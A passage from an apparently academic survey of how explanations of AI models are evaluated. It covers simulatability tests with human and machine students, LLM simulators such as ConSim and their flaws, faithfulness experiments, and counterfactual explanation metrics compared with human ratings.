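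Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that these explanations contain something specific to the model. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

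The advantage is small, since other models' explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. But this does not prove that the explanations behind this shared benefit were unfaithful. The other models had given the same answer, and if they relied on similar reasons, their explanations could also describe the original model fairly well.

A failed prediction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would expect the model to answer that pigs can use them, but if it does not classify pigs as omnivores, it can answer no without contradicting its explanation. Someone checking whether a model discriminates against junior staff needs faithful explanations, though someone who only wants to predict its answers may not.

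### Finding the steps that influence the reasoning

Some language models write long reasoning texts before answering, and readers may treat these as a record of how the model worked. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones. The texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved simple arithmetic problems.

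To measure influence, the researchers deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as influential. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They also saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential sentence.

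Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Neither spending longer on a question nor having experience with AI improved their accuracy. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

One question helps explain why the task was so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to calculate the weekly distance. At one point it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The model's earlier restatement of the problem, which includes the 60 metres, is an obvious choice, but deleting it made little difference, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the original problem.

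The test counts a sentence as unimportant if the same information appears elsewhere, even if the model used that sentence. It also measures influence on the next sentence rather than the final answer, so someone could follow the arithmetic perfectly and still score badly. The results are good evidence that people cannot identify this kind of influence by reading, but they do not show that reasoning texts are useless for predicting answers.

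Accuracy also differed between the two models, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen figure is below chance, which suggests that Qwen often did not need the sentences people thought most important.

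## Machine students and simulated users in place of people

Tests on people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so several studies of language models' explanations had another language model make the predictions. For the same reasons, researchers had already tried replacing the participants with a machine learning model in prediction tests of older explanation methods. This kind of test is a functional metric because no person takes part, but unlike a deletion score, it measures whether another system can learn from the explanation.

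### Students that imitate a teacher

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", the model being explained, from examples of its outputs. They train one student on inputs and outputs alone and another on the same examples with explanations added. The explanations' contribution is again a gain, here how much more often the student trained with explanations agrees with the teacher on new inputs.

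For the loan model, both students would study the same past applications and decisions, but one would also see which entries on each form most influenced the decision. Neither would see explanations for the new applications.

Hiding explanations during the test keeps them from revealing the teacher's answers. Suppose a method highlights the opening words of every film review that the teacher rates positive, and the words just after the opening in every review it rates negative. Anyone who knows this code can read the teacher's rating from the highlights without learning how the teacher judges reviews. Pruthi and colleagues used this trivial explanation to check their test. An explanation could also list all the teacher's weights, which would let a student copy the teacher perfectly. The researchers therefore allowed only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and included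 students built differently from the teacher.

The student can use the highlights in two ways. Many language networks rely on attention, a mechanism that weights how much each word affects the processing of the text. Training can penalise the student when its attention weights differ from the highlights. Alternatively, the student can learn to predict the highlighted words as well as the teacher's output.

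The researchers first tried this with highlights that people had marked in film reviews. After 600 reviews, a student that learned from the highlights matched 81.5% of people's verdicts, compared with 75.5% for one that learned without them. Accuracy tended to fall as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlighting (a correlation of −0.72), so the score reflects at least one simple kind of explanation quality.

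They then compared seven feature attribution methods on a BERT classifier that was 93.5% accurate on film reviews. Each method highlighted the 10% of words it rated most important. The methods disagreed widely, and LIME's selections overlapped with those of the other six by only 11% to 16%, compared with 10% for random selections.

The table shows how often some of the students agreed with the teacher. The BERT student learned by matching its attention to the highlights. The Bi-LSTM student, which used an older kind of network, learned by predicting the highlighted words.

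| Highlighted words | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | Bi-LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Highlights taken from the teacher's attention weights did best or nearly best with every student. The trivial code made the BERT student worse, as the researchers had hoped. But the Bi-LSTM student gained 4.7 points from random words and 6.3 from the trivial code, which suggests that much of its improvement came from having a second task to train on. The teacher's attention weights added only 2.3 points more than random words did.

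Scores on the test reviews also don't show what the students learned. The teacher was usually right, so highlights could raise a student's score just by making it better at judging reviews.

Rankings of the methods were fairly stable but depended on the student. Across combinations of student and training method, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. LIME helped the BERT students little but came first on two faithfulness metrics, which measure the effect of removing the highlighted words or keeping only those words. Pruthi and colleagues think LIME did well on these metrics because it also works by removing words.

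They also adapted the test for 30 online workers in three groups of ten. Each worker studied 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the teacher's output for 20 more, half of which the teacher had misclassified. With groups this small, two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The best highlights had improved the BERT students by less than three points, so a study of this size could not show whether people benefit by a similar amount.

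### Training the explainer on the student's success

Researchers can use a student's accuracy to train an explainer as well as to score explanations. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained an explainer to produce the highlights that help a student most. The name comes from teaching, where scaffolding means temporary support for a learner.

The method solves one optimisation problem inside another. Let θ be the student's settings and φ the explainer's. The inner problem trains the student:

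θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises [prediction error + β × explanation mismatch] on the training examples

Prediction error measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. Explanation mismatch measures how far the student's own highlights are from the explainer's, and β sets how much this counts. The outer problem trains the explainer:

φ* = the φ that minimises the prediction error of student θ*(φ) on other examples, without explanations

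The student learns from the current highlights and is then tested without them. The explainer changes its highlights in the direction that would have reduced the student's test errors, and the process repeats. The teacher never changes, because the aim is to explain the existing model.

Training a student from scratch after every change to the explainer would take far too long. Fernandes and colleagues instead update the student by one step and calculate how its next step would depend on the explainer. They use the result to adjust the explainer, so both models improve together.

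The explainer learns only how much each of the teacher's attention heads should contribute to the highlights. The teacher for film reviews has 48 heads, each of which produces its own set of attention weights, and most end up contributing nothing. The table shows the median agreement between five students and the teacher on film reviews and on small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

| Explanation during training | 500 reviews | 2,000 reviews | 2,250 photographs | 9,000 photographs |
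|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 84.2% | 80.2% | 85.0% |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.0% | 90.1% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Learned mixture of heads | 91.5% | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.0% |

The learned explainer made a large difference for reviews, where 500 examples with its highlights helped students more than 2,000 without any. For photographs, the advantage was small and nearly disappeared with more examples. Solving the outer problem also requires extra examples of the teacher's outputs, so the learned explainer was built with more information than the others. The teacher classified 91% of the reviews correctly, so some students may again have learned more about sentiment than about the teacher.

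Integrated gradients, one of the better methods in the study by Pruthi and colleagues, lowered the students' scores in three of these four columns. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this happened because they gave the students the method's scores for all the words instead of only the top tenth. A method's rank can therefore depend on how researchers give its results to the student, a choice that has no clear equivalent for a person looking at a page.

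The human study that followed used a different measure. Three volunteers, all graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, looked at photographs with four unlabelled heat maps and ranked the maps by how well each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The learned explainer came first, with a rating of 4.3 on a scale designed for ranking game players. The average of all attention heads was rated 0.7, and integrated gradients −2.1.

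The volunteers found the explainer's maps more natural even though nobody had trained it to imitate people. But they did not predict any of the classifier's outputs. A heat map can match human reasons and still misdescribe the model, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of the car and the road. The study therefore shows that three people found the maps plausible, but it did not test whether an explainer trained on machine students helps human students.

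### Chess concepts for a machine student and for grandmasters

In one project, researchers taught a machine first and then people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas in the program that even the best players did not know, and then teach those ideas to people.

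AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and recorded the network's activity at each step. They then looked for a direction v in that activity, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

v · (activity along the preferred continuation) is larger than v · (activity along a worse one)

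at every step. Such a direction is a candidate concept, on the assumption that the preferred continuation contains more of some idea behind the plan. The researchers also searched for concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid, by reversing the comparison. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

The search produced many candidate concepts that were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers used a machine student to help filter them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on the finished program's choices in some of those positions and measured how often it agreed with the program in the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's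 games improved much less on the concept, so the gains did not come only from extra practice.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed the 27.1% of remaining concepts that were not easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero moves its queen to begin regrouping on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four agreed with its choices more often.

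Four people are a very small sample. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved one time in 16. The reported improvement is also relative to each player's own earlier results, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of learning the concept from the effect of practice with AlphaZero's style or with the test. The machine students had a control group that studied random positions. An equivalent human control would be grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions.

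Even with those limits, this is better evidence of human learning than the ranking of heat maps, because the players had to use what they had learned. The researchers also took the players' comments as a sign that they understood AlphaZero's plans. But the result does not show that the filter works, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it. An early version of AlphaZero has the same design as its teacher, so it might easily learn patterns that a person could not. Some of the rejected concepts might also have made sense to a grandmaster.

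### A language model as the participant

Training a new student for every explanation takes time, and the student cannot read explanations as a person would. A general-purpose language model can take the test directly. ConSim, which Poché, Jacovi and colleagues published in 2025, uses such a model to evaluate concept explanations of text classifiers. Poché and other colleagues re-examined ConSim in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* in September 2026.

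The language model first reads a description of the classification task, such as identifying a person's occupation from a short biography. It may then receive the concepts that matter most for each class, written as lists of typical words, and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier mislabels half of the 40 texts, a control that Hase and Bansal also used. The researchers compare the model's score with its score when it receives no concepts.

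In the original study, sparse autoencoders and non-negative matrix factorisation (the technique behind CRAFT) were among the best methods. Some older pattern-finding methods did worse than no explanation. The new study reproduced most of this ranking with different classifiers and a different language model, then examined what the scores meant.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

The researchers gave the language model only the task description and the class names, without any of the classifier's outputs or explanations, so it could not have learned anything about that classifier. The language model still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

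To see why this is surprising, suppose there are 20 test texts, and the classifier is right about ten and wrong about ten. A simulator that always gave the true answer would match the classifier on the first ten and miss the others, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0.7 means 14 matches. At most ten can come from texts that the classifier got right, so at least four must come from its ten errors. In general,

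share of errors matched ≥ 2 × score − 1

which is 40% for a score of 0.7. If the simulator missed one of the texts that the classifier got right, it would have to match five of the errors.

The simulator must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as a classifier it had no information about. This could happen if the same texts are hard for both systems to classify, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's, or if some of the labels treated as true are wrong. Earlier researchers balanced right and wrong outputs to stop participants from succeeding by solving the task, but balancing does not fully prevent this.

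Film reviews from one of the datasets produced the opposite pattern. The simulators agreed with the true sentiment more than 90% of the time in the simplest conditions, but with the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the sentiment of the reviews themselves instead of using the classifier's past behavior to predict its output.

Explanations made little difference in either situation. For three of the four language models, concepts typically raised the score by one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. The study also tested feature attributions and written justifications, but their effects were mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Changing what the simulator saw left 77% to 90% of predictions the same, depending on the conditions compared.

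Even the quality of the concepts made little difference to the scores. For the class "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of occupations that included dentists. Telling the language model to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered the scores.

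The researchers conclude that simulators probably rely mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but note that these results do not prove the simulators did not use the explanations. Concepts helped most when the simulator had to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that explanations matter more when the simulator cannot easily work out the answer without them.

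### Hidden labels and an explanation that gives them away

One version of ConSim blocks this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". A simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography then has to work out from the examples and explanations which label means "surgeon". Explanations made a much bigger difference in this version, which could look like evidence that they were working as intended.

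To test this, the researchers invented an explanation that contains nothing about how the classifier works. Its concept for each class is the name of that class. If Ruth's bank labelled its decisions "Class 1" and "Class 2", the equivalent explanation would be that Class 2 has the concept "refusal". Ruth would learn nothing about why she was in Class 2, but a language model that knows how banks usually treat low incomes could make a good guess about the bank's decisions on other applicants.

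This empty explanation scored 0.138 higher than no explanation when the class names were hidden, but only 0.002 higher when they were visible. With the names hidden, it also scored 0.022 higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder.

The sparse autoencoder's concepts scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation, but an explanation with no information about the classifier scored higher still. The whole gain could come from explanations revealing what the labels mean. Removing class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" also reveal which label means "dentist".

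### Repairing the test

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including the empty explanation, or something like it, as a baseline whenever class names are hidden. If a real method cannot beat this baseline, the test has not shown that the method explains the classifier. The paper also recommends tasks too unfamiliar or difficult for a language model to solve from general knowledge. It recommends using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, because an average would be misleading, as Llama's results show. Researchers should report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance, and repeat the test on enough samples to make the estimates stable.

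Another recommendation is to test simulators on more of the classifier's errors. If the classifier had mislabeled 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the true answer would score only 0.2. But with only two classes, a simulator that always gave the opposite of the true answer would score 0.8, and it could learn to do this from the examples without understanding anything else about the classifier. Researchers could detect this by reporting separate scores for the classifier's errors and its correct outputs.

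The critique's simulators had no more than 15 billion parameters and did not write out reasoning before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Most of the tasks had also probably appeared in the language models' training data. The study shows that the simulators could succeed without explanations, but not how human participants would have done, because nobody tested people on the same items.

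### Comparing kinds of explanation with an agent model

Other researchers use simulated users to choose between kinds of explanation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, using models that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Pairs can show connections, such as a name in a claim that also appears in the evidence for it.

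Sun and colleagues trained an "agent model" to predict each model's outputs and measured how much explanations improved its F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They kept the number of highlighted words equal across the three kinds of explanation, so that phrases would not gain an advantage by including more text. Pairs of phrases helped the agents most, but single words did better on one of the two faithfulness measures. The researchers suggest that combining kinds of explanation could draw on the strengths of each.

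Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, they also showed the agent explanations of the test items. They argue this is safe because highlights contain only words already in the text, but the trivial code in the earlier study also used only such words, and it gave away the output completely. Ordinary attribution methods do not use a deliberate code, but they calculate highlights for the output the model gave, so an agent could still learn to read that output from them. The agent also had the same design as the model it imitated, which might make some highlights more useful to it than to a person.

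Sun and colleagues' evaluation is automated, and they rely on other work to justify using the agent in place of people. They describe the correlation between simulatability and human judgements of usefulness as established, and cite Pruthi and colleagues in support of using a machine as the simulator. Pruthi and colleagues had shown that machine students respond to damaged highlights and broadly agree with one another, but their test on people was too small to confirm gains as modest as those of their BERT students. These findings do not show that people would benefit most from pairs of phrases.

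The comparison appears again as a chapter of a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which then develops methods that combine the strengths of different explanations. The thesis also includes a study of people checking facts with AI, but that study concerns evidence and written explanations. A direct test of the agent's ranking would have people predict the same model's outputs with each of the three kinds of highlight.

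Existing comparisons suggest that simulators will differ from people. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-4's explanations to people and to language models, the models' scores rose far more than people's did. A language model also has all its examples available while it answers, whereas people often forget what they have studied. Cognitive models such as CoXAM are designed to include this limit.

### Simulated users as a first filter

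Simulated users can still save researchers much work. One set of conditions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* required about 700,000 predictions, far more than any of the human studies collected. The whole project used 590 hours of computing on high-end chips. At that scale, researchers can try dozens of explanation methods, vary how they display the results, and find faults in the test before recruiting participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for such screening when they accepted evaluation without people for methods still in development.

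The screening works only if the simulator can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Researchers can check this by giving it human-made highlights, which should help, and random or label-leaking ones, which should not. If the simulator scores about the same with all of them, researchers can learn little from its score on a new method.

A filter can also pass a useless explanation or reject a useful one. The first mistake is easier to correct because the human test should expose it, although this takes an extra group of participants. If the filter rejects a useful explanation, nobody will test it on people, and researchers may never discover the mistake. Simulators that ignore explanations make this second mistake more likely, so researchers have good reason to test several methods on people instead of only the winner, and to include a few that the filter rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues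 did something similar when they recruited people to judge the units with the lowest Machine Interpretability Scores as well as those with the highest.

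## Faithfulness and counterfactual scores checked against people

Simulated users are a fairly unusual functional metric. Researchers more often score an explanation's faithfulness, or simple properties of a counterfactual explanation, such as how many entries it changes. The tests with huskies, leaves and foxes found no clear link between heat maps' faithfulness scores and how well people could predict a classifier, but the heat maps also differed in other ways. In March 2026, Baer and colleagues published an experiment that varied only the faithfulness of the explanations.

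### Highlights that miss part of the pattern

The 200 online participants looked at line graphs and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. The researchers generated each line as a random walk of 200 points, then added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, 30 points wide, at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily find the added one just by looking.

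A heat map over the line showed where it was. The highlight looked the same over a peak as over a valley, so participants had to study the shape under it and work out the rule for themselves.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of about 50. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the right region. For the other three, they moved it sideways so that it overlapped the right region by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, 21 of the 30 highlighted points were on the added peak or valley. The highlights had the same size, colours and smoothness in every group.

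Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. They could see the highlights throughout. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right region | Average test accuracy | People who stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, with a 95% interval from 7.0 to 22.2. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and an interval from a drop of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more, which would be two extra errors in 20 predictions.

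Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further losses of faithfulness make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already only 4.4 points above guessing, so it could hardly have fallen another 10 points unless the highlights had led people to the wrong answers. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), so the results fit a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. This matters for developing explanation methods because raising faithfulness from 90% to 95% would help people a little if the decline is steady, but might not help at all if there is a threshold.

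Scores also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. With fully faithful highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test items (80%) right, while many others were close to guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%.

### Stating the rule and feeling informed

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. In the group shown fully faithful highlights, 23 people had predicted at least 80% of its decisions, but only 12 of them stated the right rule. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people in this group who stated the right rule, 12 had scored at least 80%. The link was weaker at 85% overlap, where only eight of the 17 people who stated the rule had scored that high.

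Some of these mismatches may have occurred because shapes are hard to describe in words, or because short answers are hard to judge. The two researchers who coded the answers initially agreed on 86.5% of them, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. However, about 12% of all participants described only the highlights and not the line beneath them. They may not have understood how to read the explanation, and a more faithful explanation would not fix that.

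Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully faithful highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That share fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, so more than a third of people still felt they understood an AI whose decisions their group could barely predict.

The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the fully faithful group (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the statement), but most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Even with fully faithful highlights, the ratings were informative only among people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. These subgroups were small, but the pattern suggests that ratings are least useful for identifying people whom the explanation did not help.

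### What the artificial AI can and cannot show

Participants knew nothing about these lines in advance, so they could not succeed by recognising an object or solving a familiar task. The researchers also knew exactly which region was right, so they did not have to estimate faithfulness with a metric that might be unreliable. Earlier experiments described by Baer and colleagues had compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones, for instance while people identified birds with an AI's help. Wrong explanations lowered accuracy, but possibly only because people trusted the AI too much or too little. Participants in the experiment with lines instead had to predict what the AI would do.

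The experiment's main gap is that it had no group without highlights, so we cannot tell how much the explanations contributed. The added peaks and valleys were hard to spot, so people without highlights might well have scored about 50%. In that case, fully faithful highlights would have added about 19 points and the least faithful ones almost nothing. But people without highlights might instead have learned enough from the feedback to score 60%, and then the less faithful highlights would have lowered scores by drawing attention to the wrong place.

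Real explanations can also be wrong in other ways. A feature attribution might scatter importance across a whole line or consistently exaggerate one kind of shape, and a deletion test might not detect these errors the way an overlap measure does. The simulated AI was also always right, so a highlight that was faithful to the AI also showed what mattered for the task. If a network recognises wolves by the snow, a faithful explanation would highlight the snow, which has nothing to do with wolves. The researchers suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, to see whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning.

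### Scoring counterfactual explanations

Researchers usually score counterfactual explanations on how they change the input. Suppose Ruth's bank considers two of them. One raises her income from £30,000 to £45,000, and the other does the same and also clears her £12,000 debt. The bank would approve both changed applications.

Sparsity is the number of entries that change. Proximity is the total size of the changes:

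proximity(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + …

where x is the original input and x′ is the changed one. Pounds and years are not comparable, so researchers first put each entry on a common scale, such as −1 to 1. If incomes in the bank's records run from £10,000 to £110,000, an extra £15,000 is a change of 0.3. If debts run from zero to £40,000, clearing £12,000 is a change of 0.6.

Closeness to the data is the average distance between the changed input and the most similar real cases, which here are five past applicants. Lower scores are supposed to be better on all three metrics.

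| Metric | Higher income only | Higher income and no debt |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Closeness to the data | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The closeness figures assume that most past applicants who earned about £45,000 had no debt. Raising only the income then scores better on sparsity and proximity, but the larger change produces a more typical applicant. Someone comparing the two explanations still has to decide which property matters to Ruth.

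Another study from March 2026, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues), compared these three metrics and four others with people's ratings. Diversity measures how unrelated the changed features are to one another. The oracle score checks whether a second model also assigns the changed input to the new class, and the trust score checks whether that input lies closer to its new class than to any other. Completeness measures how much of the top five features' importance, based on Shapley values, belongs to features that changed.

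The researchers used one method to generate 85 counterfactual explanations for models that predicted whether a mushroom was edible, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each of 167 online participants rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. These ratings were positively correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

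### Weak and inconsistent correlations

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (0.31). The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

The correlations differed for each kind of prediction. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with the quality score and with ratings of detail and satisfaction. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52) with several ratings. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

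The direction of these preferences is less certain than the paper suggests. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. The published averages appear to use the original scale, because understandability has the lowest average (1.87), which makes sense only if low numbers are good. If the correlations used the same numbers, people's preferences were the opposite of those described, and explanations with better trust scores received worse ratings. Either way, the correlations are equally strong and vary between datasets.

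The researchers also tested whether several metrics together could predict ratings that a single metric could not. They tried all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics with five types of prediction model. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average rating, and negative for a model that does worse. Random forests did best, but their average R² was −0.47. In the paper's most detailed example, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics lowered the best score.

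That 0.33 is probably too high, because it is the best of 127 attempts. But the negative averages may understate how useful the metrics are. There were only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, and each prediction model was trained on about four-fifths of them. With so few examples, even useful metrics could produce poor predictions.

The study was also too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. Within one dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so it could easily have missed one of 0.3. It could have produced false positives too, since about six of the 126 correlations across the three datasets would be significant by chance if no metric were related to any rating. The explanations also received similar average ratings, which left few differences for any metric to predict. The dataset behind *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from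 Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* partly avoids this problem because its creators altered some explanations to make their quality vary more.

Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric good enough to replace people's ratings should show a large correlation with them, which their study could have detected. This is reasonable, and no metric consistently showed one. The results are therefore good evidence against using the metrics in place of ratings, but they do not rule out a modest relationship. They also concern only perceived quality. Participants were not asked to predict what the models would do, so the study cannot show whether the metrics track comprehension.

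### Why human approval is a poor test of faithfulness

A metric may be valid even if it doesn't match people's ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. People's ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility.

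This matters most when an explanation is convincing but false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation sounds sensible but misdescribes the model, the judge may accept a prediction she would have questioned if she had known the real reasons for it. A developer who chooses explanations by how much people approve of them could make this more likely.

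They also object to using people's performance on a task as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random nouns and verbs when a model is right, and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so their decisions would improve even though the highlights don't show which words influenced the model.

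These arguments strongly defend deletion tests and other faithfulness metrics against the complaint that people dislike high-scoring explanations, but they defend counterfactual metrics much less well. All the counterfactual explanations that people rated changed the model's output, just as both of Ruth's are true of the bank's model. Researchers prefer those with fewer changes because they expect people to find them easier to understand or act on.

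Satisfaction ratings are still a poor way to check it, since people are often satisfied with explanations that teach them little. Liedeker and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) that, according to its title, found better learning from the closest counterfactuals than from "plausible" ones, which resemble real data. Proximity might therefore be a reasonable guide to what people learn, even if not to what they like.

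The experiment with highlighted lines avoids the objections of Jacovi and Goldberg, because the researchers set the faithfulness of the highlights and never asked participants to judge it. Its results partly support faithfulness metrics, since people predicted the AI better when the highlights were fully faithful than when only 70% or 55% faithful. But the results challenge the assumption that a better score always means better understanding, which Jacovi and Goldberg do not make.

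Their own proposal depends on tests like this one. They don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and say when a method is "*sufficiently faithful* to be useful in practice". A computer can estimate that an explanation is 85% faithful, but researchers have to observe people using it to learn whether that is enough.

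### Training a program to predict human ratings

Some researchers have tried to combine the speed of a functional metric with human judgement by training a program to predict how people would rate an explanation. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) uses language models to predict whether people's average rating of a counterfactual explanation will be low, medium or high. Without special training, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time in one test, compared with 33% for guessing. After further training on human ratings, accuracy in predicting satisfaction ratings reached 88% in a test with six hand-picked questions. The test was very small, but it suggests that ratings can be fairly predictable even when simple metrics do not capture them.

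In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built PASTA, a similar scorer for image classifiers. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 people in India, covering 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods. Raters judged, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether they could trust it, and whether it was easy to understand. PASTA uses an existing image-and-language model to convert each explanation into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the ratings.

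On new images and explanation methods, the best version of PASTA was much better at predicting whether people would agree with an explanation than whether they would find it clear. For the question of whether an explanation matched the rater's own, PASTA's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. An individual rater's correlation was 0.84, but that figure is inflated because the rater's own answer helped determine the most common rating. For the question of how easy an explanation was to understand, the correlations were 0.25 for PASTA and 0.72 for a rater.

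The ratings themselves were almost unrelated to faithfulness. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured faithfulness in four ways, and the correlations between these measures and the ratings for agreement, trust and clarity ranged from −0.05 to 0.11. They conclude that ratings and faithfulness metrics measure complementary qualities. This supports the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and it means that a program trained only on these ratings is unlikely to learn to recognise a faithful explanation.

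The raters also had preferences that such a program could learn. They tended to favour concept explanations that resembled their own written reasons for the classification, and overall they preferred heat maps to concept explanations. This preference does not show that people learn more from heat maps. In the husky test, CRAFT's concepts did better than any heat map, although PASTA's raters saw different kinds of concept explanation.

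### What happens when the score becomes the goal

Kazmierczak and colleagues used PASTA to alter heat maps from RISE, which normally weights each partly covered image by the model's score for it. They changed the weight to

weight = λ × predicted human rating + (1 − λ) × model's score

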